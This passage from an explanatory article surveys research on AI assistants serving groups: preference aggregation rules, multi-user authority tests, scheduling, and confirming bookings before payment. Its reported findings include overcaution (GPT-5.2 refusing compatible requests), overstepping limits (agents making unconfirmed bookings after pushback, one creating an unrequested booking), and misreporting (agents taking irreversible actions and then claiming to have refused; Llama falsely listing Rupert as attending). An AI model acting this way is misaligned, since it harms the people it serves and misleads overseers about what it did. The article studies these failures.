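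How well an agent handled the conversation was a poor guide to the quality of its plan. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the agents' conduct, including how well they questioned people and mediated between them. It gave GPT-5.1 85 out of 100, second only to DeepSeek's 92, but GPT-5.1's plans ranked fifth of nine on utility. Gemini's grades were not far from human ones. Three people who graded 100 of the conversations differed from Gemini by 0.77 points on a five-point scale and from one another by 0.62.

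### Were the plans really impossible?

At most 12% of any model's plans passed all nine checks, but most of the errors would not have ruined a trip. By far the most common was leaving out travel within a city, such as the walk or taxi ride between a museum and a restaurant. DeepSeek's 1,950 plans contained about 42,000 of these omissions, or more than 20 per plan. Most travellers could fix them in a few minutes with a phone.

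Other errors, such as overlapping activities and visits outside opening hours, were 5 to 50 times less frequent than missing journeys. But each plan had so many missing journeys that, even at these lower rates, many plans could contain a serious mistake. The published percentage combines harmless omissions with serious errors, so it doesn't show how much of a plan a group could follow. This distinction matters a good deal for an assistant that also makes bookings, because fixing a ticket for a closed museum costs more than adding a missing taxi.

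### How far the results reach

Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 without its reasoning mode, but almost all the other models had theirs on, so GPT-5.1's scores don't show the best it could do. None of the nine models tested as planners was a Claude or Gemini model, and none was as new as the GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 that Du tested. Most were Chinese, and all were available by the spring of 2026. Newer models may do considerably better.

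The choice of simulator seems to matter less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 64.0% of the wishes in the published results, where the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the travellers, and 64.5% in the first version of the paper, where Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Being tested with a simulator from the same model family therefore doesn't seem to have helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both simulators followed the same strict rules, so the similar scores don't show that people would behave the same way.

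Real friends would probably make the task easier by volunteering wishes, complaining about early starts and correcting the assistant without being asked. They would probably also make it harder, because they contradict themselves, ignore questions and lose patience, while the simulated travellers answer consistently every time. Real groups can also reject a draft, but in this test the first complete plan was final, which leaves out the stage at which many groups discover what they want. All the trips were within China, with Chinese maps, trains and prices, so the results may not carry over to places where the assistant has poorer data.

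### Reading the chats of real friends

The simulated travellers express themselves unusually clearly. Their instructions tie each strength of preference to a tone of voice, and the agent's instructions list the phrases for each strength. Friends writing to one another don't follow such rules. Lim, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model understands friends' messages in *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making*.

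The researchers used 47 chats from LINE, Japan's most popular messaging service, in which groups of three to five friends chose a restaurant. The friends then had to eat there and send in a photograph and a receipt, so the decisions were real, although made within a study. Experts in travel behaviour read the chats and labelled who proposed what, how each person felt about each restaurant, and why. The researchers then tested whether GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o could produce the same labels.

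Lim and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that are right (precision, $P$) with the share of the right entries that the model found (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect answer scores 1. Both missing and invented entries lower the score, unlike the completeness measure in the travel test.

| What the model had to work out | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
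|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which restaurants came up | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Who first proposed each restaurant | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Which restaurant the group chose | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| How each person felt about each restaurant | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| How strongly each person pushed their ideas | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| How readily each person accepted others' ideas | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Why each person felt that way | 0.38 | 0.37 |

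(In its discussion of GPT-5's errors, the paper gives 0.73 for feelings and 0.44 for reasons. The 0.73 matches GPT-4o's score, so the table is probably the better guide.)

GPT-5 was nearly perfect at finding things that the friends had written down. It was slightly worse at identifying the group's final choice, which it got wrong in 38 of 705 attempts, or about one in nineteen. In some of these cases it found no choice at all. In 24 of the 47 chats, the friends referred to the chosen place only by its type of food, as in "Italian", and errors were more likely when the list contained two Italian restaurants. It also made mistakes when the conversation turned to another restaurant just before or after the decision.

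GPT-5 tended to read people's feelings as more positive than they were. It labelled 9.7% of neutral attitudes as positive, but only 3.5% of positive ones as neutral. In the five chats where it did worst, it also labelled 8.3% of negative attitudes as neutral. Lim and colleagues call this an "optimism bias". The bias was far stronger when GPT-5 judged how people responded to one another. In an analysis that concentrated on the low-scoring chats, when the experts had labelled a response moderate, GPT-5 labelled it agreeable 96% of the time. GPT-4o made the same error about responses, but its errors about attitudes to restaurants were slightly more often too negative, so the bias doesn't appear in every language model on every task.

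A few overly positive readings of people's attitudes can change which option a rule picks. Suppose a positive attitude counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, and three friends feel 1, 0 and −1 about a ramen bar and 1, 0 and 0 about a curry house. The curry house has the higher sum and the higher minimum, so the additive rule and least misery both choose it. If the model rates the neutral friend as positive about ramen and the unhappy one as neutral, the ramen bar's scores become 1, 1 and 0. It now wins under the additive rule and ties under least misery, which can't protect a friend whose dislike the model missed.

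The reasons behind people's attitudes were the hardest to recover. GPT-5 identified 71% of the cases in which the experts attributed an attitude to the person's schedule, but only 37% of those in which the person supported a restaurant because everybody could accept it. Someone who agrees for the sake of peace has already made a concession, and if the model records it as a preference, the rule will count it as something they wanted.

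For subjective labels, the scores measure agreement with the experts, who may have misread some of the friends. Still, GPT-5 did hardly better than GPT-4o on reasons, though it improved almost everywhere else that the older model had room to improve. The four prompting techniques that Lim and colleagues compared for this task also made little difference. In a live chat, unlike when reading old transcripts, the assistant can ask the friend, preferably in private, whether she likes ramen or is only being polite.

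## Does every member count equally?

The additive rule and least misery both treat all members alike, but in many groups members do not have an equal say. A parent may make the final decision about a family holiday because of her *role*. A flatmate may expect more say because of his *stake*, for example if he is paying most of the bill or the new washing machine will stand next to his bedroom.

The assistant's choice may also favor whoever types the request, writes the most messages or sounds the most certain. Few people would consider typing the request a good reason to give someone more say.

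### Three people buy a sofa

Three people who share a house want a new sofa. The first will pay 60% of the price, the second 30% and the third 10%. They rate three sofas from 0 to 10.

| Sofa | Pays 60% | Pays 30% | Pays 10% | Sum | Weighted by payment | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6.0 | 6 |

The weighted column multiplies each rating by the share that person pays, so X gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. The additive rule picks Y, the payment-weighted sum picks X, and least misery picks Z, even though all three people rated honestly and the arithmetic is right each time.

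Weighting by payment nearly lets the first person decide alone. Suppose her share changes while the other two keep splitting the rest three to one. Y wins if she pays less than 50%, X wins if she pays more than 52%, and the compromise, Z, wins only in between.

Payment weights can also count money twice. If the first person rated X at 9 partly because it is cheap, her rating already reflects what the sofa would cost her, and multiplying it by 0.6 counts that cost again. The three would need to know whether their ratings took price into account.

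Members' stakes also depend on how much they will use the purchase. If the first person works away and will do only 20% of the sitting, while the others do 40% each, weighting by use gives Y 6.6, Z 6.0 and X 3.8. Her payment favors X, but her absence favors Y. The household can't use a formula to settle which reason matters more, though it could avoid some of the trouble by choosing Y and letting her pay less.

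Least misery is harder to weight than the sum. If the assistant multiplies each rating by the person's share and picks the sofa with the highest minimum, the third person, who pays least, decides the result, because their weighted ratings are the lowest for every sofa (0.2 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.6 for Z). This method picks Y. It would make more sense to weight each person's shortfall from a perfect 10 and choose the sofa whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. That sofa is X, at 2.1, compared with 3.0 for Y and 2.4 for Z. An instruction to "protect the unhappiest person, but take into account who pays" could therefore be read in two opposite ways.

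A member's role often limits the group's options instead of giving that member's ratings more weight. A parent choosing a sofa with two teenagers might set a maximum price and rule out sofa X if it is over the limit. Her ratings of the remaining sofas, Y and Z, need not count for more than the teenagers' ratings.

### One label for every user

A *principal* is a person whose wishes or instructions the assistant is meant to serve. The three housemates would all be principals, but developers train language models mostly on conversations with only one principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, attribute this to the format of the training data and to the training goal.

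Chat software passes a conversation to the model as one text, with labels that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had only one label for all users. If two housemates write, the software has to put both messages under that label, with their names inside the text. The model can read the names, but it has to work out that they belong to different people with different interests.

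The training goal has a similar limitation. Developers first train a model to imitate one good reply to each conversation. They then usually train a second model to predict which of two replies people prefer, and use its score as a reward. Each reply gets a single score that reflects what an average judge would think of it, even if the reply is excellent for one housemate and poor for another.

This explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it by training a model on conversations with several principals. Their results, described below, show that some recent models handle several people's instructions well despite the format.

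They write the assistant's task as a weighted sum with limits. Leaving out the terms for each user's private information and rank, it is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathcal{F}$$

Here $a$ is an action the assistant could take, $U_i(a)$ is its value to user $i$, $w_i$ is that user's weight, which must be zero or more, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions. If the weights are equal and every action is permitted, the formula is the additive rule. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it picks sofa X. The parent's price limit would restrict $\mathcal{F}$.

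The formula can also represent a strict ranking of members. If ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 let the first person decide, the second break any ties, and the third break any that remain. This works because one point from a higher-ranked person always outweighs the combined ratings of everyone ranked below.

The least misery rule, which picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, can't be expressed as a weighted sum of members' ratings. If two people rate three options 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4, least misery picks the third. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two options scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. Using a weighted sum therefore assumes, before any weights are chosen, that a large enough gain for one person can make up for a loss to another.

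### What developers have published

This formula does not determine its own weights, and developers' guidelines for model behavior supply few of them. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by message type, with OpenAI's own rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Within one level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. This is sensible for one person who changes her mind, but for housemates who share the user label, applying it literally would give the decision to whoever typed last. The document does not rank people within the user level.

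Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers situations with several users. If the operator (the business that deploys the model) explains how to prioritise them, Claude should generally follow those instructions. One user may have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, much as in a human organisation. This suits a workplace, where somebody has assigned the responsibilities. But three housemates have no operator to rank them, and the constitution gives no rule for adding up or balancing their wishes.

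### Obeying the higher rank

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on invented office workers whose priorities were fixed in advance. Every worker had an authority level from 1 to 10, with an intern at 1, a manager at 6 and a chief executive at 9 or 10.

In each of the first test's 304 scenarios, a model received requests from two to ten people at once and had to decide which to accept and which to refuse. In one example, the chief executive wants to stop developing a new product and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to carry on and post about it on a personal blog. Each wrong acceptance or refusal lowers the F1 score, which is out of 100 here.

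A second test, with 1,298 scenarios, had the models write the replies themselves. The prompt told them to put the person with more authority first in any conflict and otherwise to satisfy everybody. A program then checked the requirements it could verify, such as a word limit. The table gives results for seven of the models, with a meeting-scheduling test in the last column.

| | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Meetings scheduled |
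|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5% | 22.9% |

Newer versions did not always choose better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing requests, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored low largely because it refused too many requests. It kept only 46% of the requests that it could have kept together, and found exactly the right set in 11% of the scenarios. Refusing a request that conflicts with nothing denies one person their wish without helping anyone else.

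Most models also carried out instructions less well when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. A further test of four models only partly supports the idea that accuracy fell because the models had to handle several people's requests at once. Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios with conflicts, giving each model only the request of a highest-ranking user. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two stronger models, the scenarios with conflicts may have contained harder instructions.

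In another check, the researchers showed job titles beside the authority levels and reversed the usual order, so that an intern or another junior employee often had the highest authority. They explained in the prompt that authority came from responsibility for the task, not the title. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly went by the titles despite the explanation. The interval around that drop runs from about 1 to 12 points, so its size is uncertain. A family could have the same problem if it let a twelve-year-old choose her birthday outing and the assistant kept deferring to her father.

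These tests measure whether a model obeys priorities that somebody else has set, not whether it combines people's wishes fairly. A score of 97 shows that a model gave way to the chief executive when the rules required it, but the test does not cover how much the engineer's disappointment should count. Yang and colleagues leave general preference aggregation to later work and describe the fixed hierarchy as a setting of the test, not as advice. They argue that in real use, authority should come from something people can inspect, such as ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decision. They also warn that going by seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power in an organisation.

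In Du's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 often chose different sides when nobody set the priorities. Both can follow a ranking almost perfectly, so their disagreement did not come from failing to understand that people have different claims.

### Finding a time for everyone

The meeting test is closer to what friends ask of an assistant, because nobody outranks anybody. In each of its 216 scenarios, the assistant must reconcile the available times of a list of participants, some required and some optional. The participants reveal all their constraints at the start in half of the scenarios, and keep some back until the assistant asks in the other half. The assistant succeeds if the final time suits every required participant.

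The formula gives the users equal weights, but labeling participants "required" or "optional" also weights them, and rather drastically. Each required participant has a veto, while an optional participant's absence doesn't count against success, although the researchers record attendance separately.

Even the best model, GLM-5.3, failed in a fifth of the cases. It succeeded in 85% of the scenarios with full disclosure and 75% of those where it had to ask. In one failure by the older Llama 3 70B, the model was scheduling a meeting for six people. Rupert wrote that on Wednesday he was free only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of system maintenance, and Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00. Llama had already proposed 10:30, which the other four accepted. Instead of asking those four about 11:00, it announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that this worked for him too, and listed him as attending.

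Rupert had a veto under the rules of the test but lost it because the model ignored what he wrote. The effect on him was the same as having a weight of zero, although this was a mistake and not a choice between aggregation rules.

When the researchers replaced the participants with a single organiser who answered from everyone's calendars, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models tested. GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94% in the full-disclosure scenarios. The constraints were the same, so keeping track of several people seems to have been the main difficulty. This supports the single-principal explanation better than the instruction tests do.

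The simulated organiser only passed on what the calendars contained, while a real one may forget or soften what the others want. The simulation therefore does not show that one friend should speak to the assistant on behalf of the rest.

The success rates depend on which model plays the participants. DeepSeek-V3 played them in the main test. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini played them instead, the three models that were retested succeeded 3 to 28 percentage points less often. The figures are useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how often a real meeting would fail. Success also fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

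### Weight that nobody assigned

An assistant can give some members more weight without anybody intending it, for example by counting wishes instead of people. Suppose one friend mentions nine wishes for a trip, another mentions three and a third mentions one, and the assistant picks the plan that fulfills the most wishes. The first friend then gets 69% of the weight (9 of 13 wishes) because she wrote more.

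Yang and colleagues suspect that models without a rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording or whoever appears most often, but their tests don't isolate either effect. The closest experiment is in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), where one language-model agent decides after consulting others. When the others argued for a wrong answer, the deciding agent became less accurate as their arguments got longer. The paper calls this the "dominant speaker effect".

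Two differences limit how far this applies to a group chat. The speakers were AI agents rather than people, and the questions had correct answers, so the researchers could identify a harmful influence. When a group is choosing a restaurant, a long message may sway the model because of its length or because it gives better reasons, and the result would look the same either way. *Who Does What?* (2026), a survey of the roles that people assign to language models in decisions, finds that researchers have hardly studied how group dynamics affect decisions that people make with these models. Most of the work it covers evaluates groups of artificial agents.

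The problem is older than language models. *Accounting for Bossy Users in Context-Aware Group* points out that a conventional group recommender tuned only for accuracy may learn to disadvantage submissive members. Such a system learns to predict what groups chose, so if a bossy member usually got his way, the most accurate prediction is that he will again. One of the paper's data sets records the musical preferences of 280 people, both alone and in groups. The proposed recommender recovered the groups' choices at least as well as the rivals tested, with fairness guarantees similar to those of other fair systems, so protecting quiet members did not have to reduce accuracy.

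A person's age, gender or background might also change what the group gets. Antonela Tommasel examined this in a 2024 study, "Fairness Matters". As Waterschoot and colleagues describe it, three language models recommended films to groups, with and without members' sensitive attributes in the prompt, and Tommasel compared the results with an additive baseline. The attributes did affect the recommendations, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary, *LLMs Impact Group Recommendation Fairness*, which doesn't give the size of the effect. The study is an early look at the question, but its models are now at least two years old, so it can't show what current assistants do.

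Later work has concentrated on single users. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 a signal such as age, gender or language, but nothing about the person's tastes, and found consistent biases in the recommendations. A group assistant has similarly little information about a member who has hardly written anything. If it guesses her tastes from stereotypes about her age, she gets full weight in the total, but that weight goes to tastes that may not be hers.

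In *CFaiRLLM*, Deldjoo and di Noia (2024) criticise earlier studies for treating every difference between recommendations with and without an attribute as unfair, since some differences may reflect the user's actual preferences. Whether this objection applies to a group depends on how much the assistant already knows about its members' preferences. If the three housemates have rated every sofa, knowing that one of them is 70 adds nothing to her ratings and shouldn't change the choice under any of the rules. If she has said nothing about sofas, her age might support a reasonable guess about seat height, which the assistant could check by asking her.

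## How can a chosen rule be built into an assistant that books and buys?

Undoing a booking can cost money. If an assistant has bought four friends non-refundable tickets to Lisbon and one of them dislikes the idea, acting on her objection would mean losing money, which gives the others a new reason to overrule her.

A booking can also commit people who took no part in the conversation. For example, a friend who is at work while the others chat may find that she owes a quarter of a hotel bill for a weekend when she is busy. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that are built around one user but affect other people, including some who never address the assistant. Only five of the 118 risks it catalogues concern travel planning and booking, so researchers have hardly studied this case.

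The assistant may also be wrong about the facts behind a booking. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent act only if, for each claim the act depends on, the agent has seen that the claim is true, the user has vouched for it, or the agent has disclosed it while the act can still be undone. For the friends, the claims would include that all four are free and that each can afford the price.

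The experiments tested simpler claims, such as whether only one reservation matches a name. When a search returned a count of two matches but showed only one, most of 36 older agents acted on the one they could see. Listing both records stopped most of them. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then did not act. But if the software stores "all four agree" without noting who wrote it, no model can tell a friend's own consent from somebody else's report of it.

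The friends also shouldn't rely on the assistant's account of what it did, because the booking confirmation is better evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

### Limits and preferences

Suppose the four friends are choosing among three cities, and the fourth friend can spend at most 400 euros. The ratings and prices are invented.

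| City | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum | Lowest | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 30 | 2 | €560 |
| Lisbon | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 28 | 3 | €390 |
| Rome | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 26 | 6 | €350 |

The additive rule would send all four to Oslo, which one of them can't afford. Her budget cap is a *hard limit*, a condition that an option must meet however much the others would gain from breaking it. Allergies and available travel dates are usually hard limits too. A *preference*, such as wanting a beach, can be outweighed by somebody else's wish.

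Ratings are a poor way to express a limit. If the fourth friend lowered Oslo's rating from 2 to 0, its total would still be 28, level with Lisbon's. The travel test by Cheng and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it deducts points for exceeding the budget, and a plan can gain them back. Least misery works better when an option has a 0, but it fails when every option has at least one 0.

It is safer to remove the forbidden options before applying any rule. If $A$ is the full list of options, the rule then chooses only from

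$$F = \{a \in A : a \text{ meets every member's limits}\}$$

A rating can't restore an option that has been removed from the list. The software also needs a rule for missing information. For example, it should leave out a restaurant that hasn't answered a question about nuts until the restaurant replies.

The hard part is telling firm limits from preferences. "I'd rather not spend more than 400" could be either, so the assistant can ask whether the person would stay at home rather than pay 430. It should ask in private, since few people want to answer that in front of friends who earn more.

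Members also have a reason to exaggerate their dislikes, because a limit works as a veto. If the fourth friend refused Lisbon instead of rating it 3, only Rome would be left, and she alone would have decided. A group could agree beforehand that only health, money and dates count as limits, and leave tastes to the ratings.

Even when people state their limits honestly, the list shrinks quickly. If each of four friends independently ruled out a fifth of the options, about 41% would remain ($0.8^4$), and with eight friends about 17%. If no options remain, the assistant should report which limits conflict and let the people concerned relax one, because an aggregation rule can't determine whose limit, such as an allergy, to ignore.

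### A procedure for the four friends

The procedure below is an illustration that combines pieces of the research. Nobody has tested all of it with a real group.

1. The assistant asks each friend for her ratings and limits, then shows her its record so that she can correct it.
2. Ordinary code removes every option that breaks a limit.
3. The code applies each rule that the group is willing to consider.
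4. If the rules agree and the group has authorised the assistant to book in that case, it goes straight to the final check.
5. If they disagree, or the group has given no such authority, the assistant shows each outcome, with who loses by it, and asks.
6. Before paying, the assistant checks the limits again, shows the exact purchase and waits for everyone it binds to confirm.

For the four friends, step 2 removes Oslo. Among the remaining cities, the additive rule picks Lisbon by 28 to 26, and the least-misery rule picks Rome by 6 to 3. The rules disagree, so the assistant is not allowed to book.

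It would instead explain that Lisbon leaves the fourth friend at 3, while Rome raises her to 6 but lowers the first and third friends' scores by two points each and the second friend's by one. This is the structured deferral that Du observed in models told to consult the user, with each person's losses stated. Showing outcomes instead of rules also keeps the message short, because only two cities are left however many rules the code applies.

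If the fourth friend had rated Lisbon 7 instead of 3, both rules would have picked it, and an authorised assistant could have moved on to the final check. How often the rules agree depends on which ones the group uses. Suppose the group adds approval voting to the original example. Rome wins by four approvals to three if ratings above 5 count as approval, but Lisbon wins by three to two if only ratings above 6 count. Each added rule gives the assistant more occasions to ask the group, which is welcome when booking a holiday but tiresome when ordering a takeaway.

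The first step needs particular care. Lisbon leads by two points, so if the assistant had guessed one friend's rating of Lisbon from her messages and put it three points too high, correcting it would make the additive rule choose Rome. The code could test for this by changing each rating slightly and reporting whether the winner changes.

The friends might also reconsider Oslo. The other three could offer to cover the 160 euros above the fourth friend's cap, but only she can lift her limit, and she may not want the favour. If she accepted, Oslo would return to the list and win under the additive rule, while least misery would still pick Rome. Even mentioning Oslo's removal puts her privacy at risk, because the three friends who were keen on it can easily guess whose limit it broke.

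Prices can change between the choice and the payment. If the Lisbon trip went up by 15 euros, it would cost 405 and exceed the cap, and the assistant would have to return to step 2. The assistant also needs to do a final check for opening hours and overlapping activities, since plans in the travel test sometimes got them wrong.

### Waiting for everyone's yes

A developer could write "get everyone's confirmation before paying" in the assistant's instructions and hope that the model complies. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on 50 airline customer-service tasks with simulated customers, where the airline's policy required an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Claude Haiku 5.5 always followed the policy when customers were cooperative. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 also made no unconfirmed changes in a partial run of 20 tasks, under a looser definition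 of a yes.

Sikaroudi then had each customer push back once, telling the agent to "just do it and stop asking". GPT-4.1 went ahead without a yes in 13 of 50 tasks, and Haiku did so in 29 of 128 runs. In one case, GPT-4.1 created a booking the customer had never requested.

Concordat, a software library built by Sikaroudi, takes the decision away from the model by offering it the booking tools only when the customer's latest message contains a yes. The model can still look things up at any time. No unconfirmed changes occurred, but Sikaroudi notes that this was guaranteed because the software and the measurement used the same test for a yes. The more informative result is that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Haiku completed 105 of 128 runs, compared with 112 before, and GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 before. Neither difference was significant.

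Many of the violations would have gone unnoticed from the scores alone. In the first Haiku run with pushback, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final bookings matched the expected result. Similarly, a group that likes its hotel may never learn that the assistant booked it before everyone had agreed.

Sikaroudi's test had one customer. For the friends, the software would have to wait until all four had confirmed the same itinerary, and start again if the hotel or price changed. One friend's "just book it" would then not count for the others. Each friend should confirm with a button, because a search for the word "yes" would accept "yes, but not that one". The group also needs to decide what happens if someone doesn't reply, since fares may rise while the others wait. Booking three places and leaving the fourth open would commit only the friends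 who had agreed.

Payment systems add their own check, but only for one person. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for purchases that software agents make. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorise a purchase. The user can see the exact purchase and sign it, or sign a set of constraints in advance and let the agent complete any purchase that meets them. Ordinary code, not a language model, must verify the signatures and constraints.

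Signing constraints in advance works well for hard limits, such as a maximum price and fixed dates, but much less well for an aggregation rule. The protocol lets developers define new kinds of constraint, but the merchant has to check them, so a constraint such as "the least-misery choice" would require sending the airline all four friends' ratings. The group's software can instead apply the rule before sending anything to the merchant.

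The specification refers throughout to "the User" and does not describe joint approval. If the first friend pays for everybody, her signature is good evidence that she approved the purchase, but not that the other three did. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that, even for a single shopper, signed records of this kind do not show that the basket matched what the person had asked for, and that they work only with merchants that have adopted them.

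### Agents that propose and vote

Two systems from 2026 build a decision rule into the software, though neither makes bookings. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), several language-model agents, each playing an invented person, plan a day out together. They take turns to search, ask questions and propose itineraries. After each proposal, the other agents vote on whether it replaces the current plan. The meeting ends when all the agents, one after another, declare themselves satisfied, or when it reaches a limit on turns.

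The person who sets up the meeting picks the voting rule. The choices are majority voting, unanimity, one named decider, "most pleasure" and "least misery". Under the last two, the agents score each plan on a ten-point scale. As the name suggests, under least misery a new plan replaces the current one if its lowest score is at least as high as the current plan's lowest score.

The rule labelled "most pleasure", however, compares the sums of the scores, so it is really the additive rule. Suppose the current plan scores 7, 7, 6 and 6, and somebody proposes one that scores 10, 2, 2 and 2. The usual most-pleasure rule would adopt the new plan, because its highest score is 10. Kikuta's version would keep the current plan, because its total is 26 and the new plan's is 16. Adding the scores is arguably more sensible, but a group that chose "most pleasure" by name would get a different rule from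 the one it chose.

Kikuta ran 50 meetings of three agents at each of three levels of conflict. In the "conflicting" meetings, at least one agent had to give something up. A language model scored from 1 to 10 how well the final plan met each agent's goals.

| | Aligned wishes | Mixed wishes | Conflicting wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per meeting | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Proposals per meeting | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
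| Meetings that ended in agreement | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Participants scoring 4 or less | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The last row corresponds to 1, 2 and 17 of 150 participants. If the 17 were spread one to a meeting, a third of the conflicting meetings left somebody badly off. Yet nearly all of those meetings ended with every agent declaring itself satisfied. In one, two agents repeatedly rejected the proposals of a third, called Elena, until one of them urged her to finish. She gave in, and her satisfaction with the final plan was 3.

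These are simulated people judged by a model, so the percentages don't predict how friends would feel. But the pattern is familiar enough to suggest that the assistant should collect final confirmations privately, because someone who says yes in front of an impatient group may only want the discussion to end.

All these meetings used majority voting, so they can't show whether least misery would have protected Elena. The program could run the same 50 conflicting meetings under each rule, which would be an easy and useful comparison. When wishes differed, agents who spoke first had fewer proposals accepted than those who spoke second or third, probably because later speakers knew more about what the others wanted.

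The program also checks each itinerary against a shared budget and time window, and has the model retry up to three times if it breaks either. With two of the five models tested, no new proposals broke these constraints. But the check uses the model's own estimates of what each stop costs, so an itinerary can pass and still be too expensive. An individual's limits, such as an allergy, go into the description of her character together with her likes and dislikes, and no code enforces them.

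Kikuta also suggests having an agent play a friend who can't attend, so that the others can take her views into account. This might remind them that she hates early starts. But it would be a poor way to get her consent, because the agent knows only what somebody wrote about her, and she would still have to pay.

### Priorities in the software around the model

Harness-MU is a program that controls what a language model sees and sends when it serves several people. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, designed it for workplaces where users have fixed ranks, like those in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It handles a set of requests in four stages:

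1. Code records each user's rank and permissions before the model does anything.
2. The model plans how to treat each user. The instructions forbid it to change the ranks.
3. Separate runs of the model each write the reply to one user, without seeing the others' conversations.
4. Code checks the replies. It sends some failures back for correction and replaces any reply that reveals protected information.

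Fan and colleagues compared this with a single model that handled all the users. The table shows the percentage of instructions that the replies followed. Where requests conflicted, the percentage counts only those from the highest-ranking users.

| | No conflict: model alone | No conflict: Harness-MU | Conflict: model alone | Conflict: Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
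| Qwen3.6 35B | 91% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 96% | 58% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42% | 91% | 31% | 78% |

The weakest models gained most. A small part of this gain came from code that checked for things like a required closing phrase. GPT-4.1 nano reached 83% on requests without conflict before any correction, so most of its gain came from the earlier stages, including the separate runs. The correction stage also used the same checks as the scoring, an advantage that the model alone did not have. The method needs many more calls to the model, although running them in parallel made one of the tests 11% faster.

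Obedience to the top rank left little for everybody else. When requests conflicted, accuracy averaged per user was only 14% to 18% with Harness-MU, which Fan and colleagues attribute to lower-ranking requests that the system had to refuse. This is intended. Each user has some core goals and some optional wishes, and the only core goals that bind the system are those of the highest-ranking users:

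$$G^* = \bigcup \{G_k : \alpha_k = \max_j \alpha_j\}$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of user $k$'s core goals and $\alpha_k$ is that user's rank. Within these constraints, the system tries to maximize the sum of all users' satisfaction, weighted by rank.

For the four friends, the definition's effect depends heavily on their ranks. If all four have the same rank, everyone's core goals bind, and the formula removes the options that break a limit and applies the additive rule to the rest. It would pick Lisbon. If the first friend pays for the trip and the group ranks her above the others, only her limits bind, not the fourth friend's budget cap or another friend's nut allergy. A household that wants to give the payer more say should therefore give her preferences more weight and keep everyone's limits at the same rank.

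Harness-MU's privacy check could also help with the fourth friend's cap, if she wants to keep it private. In the tests, the system never revealed protected information to an unauthorised user, whichever model it used. But the check looks for particular strings of text, and so did the scoring. The check would stop a message containing "400 euros", but not one explaining that somebody in the group can't afford Oslo.

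## Should the rule be stated, and who should choose it?

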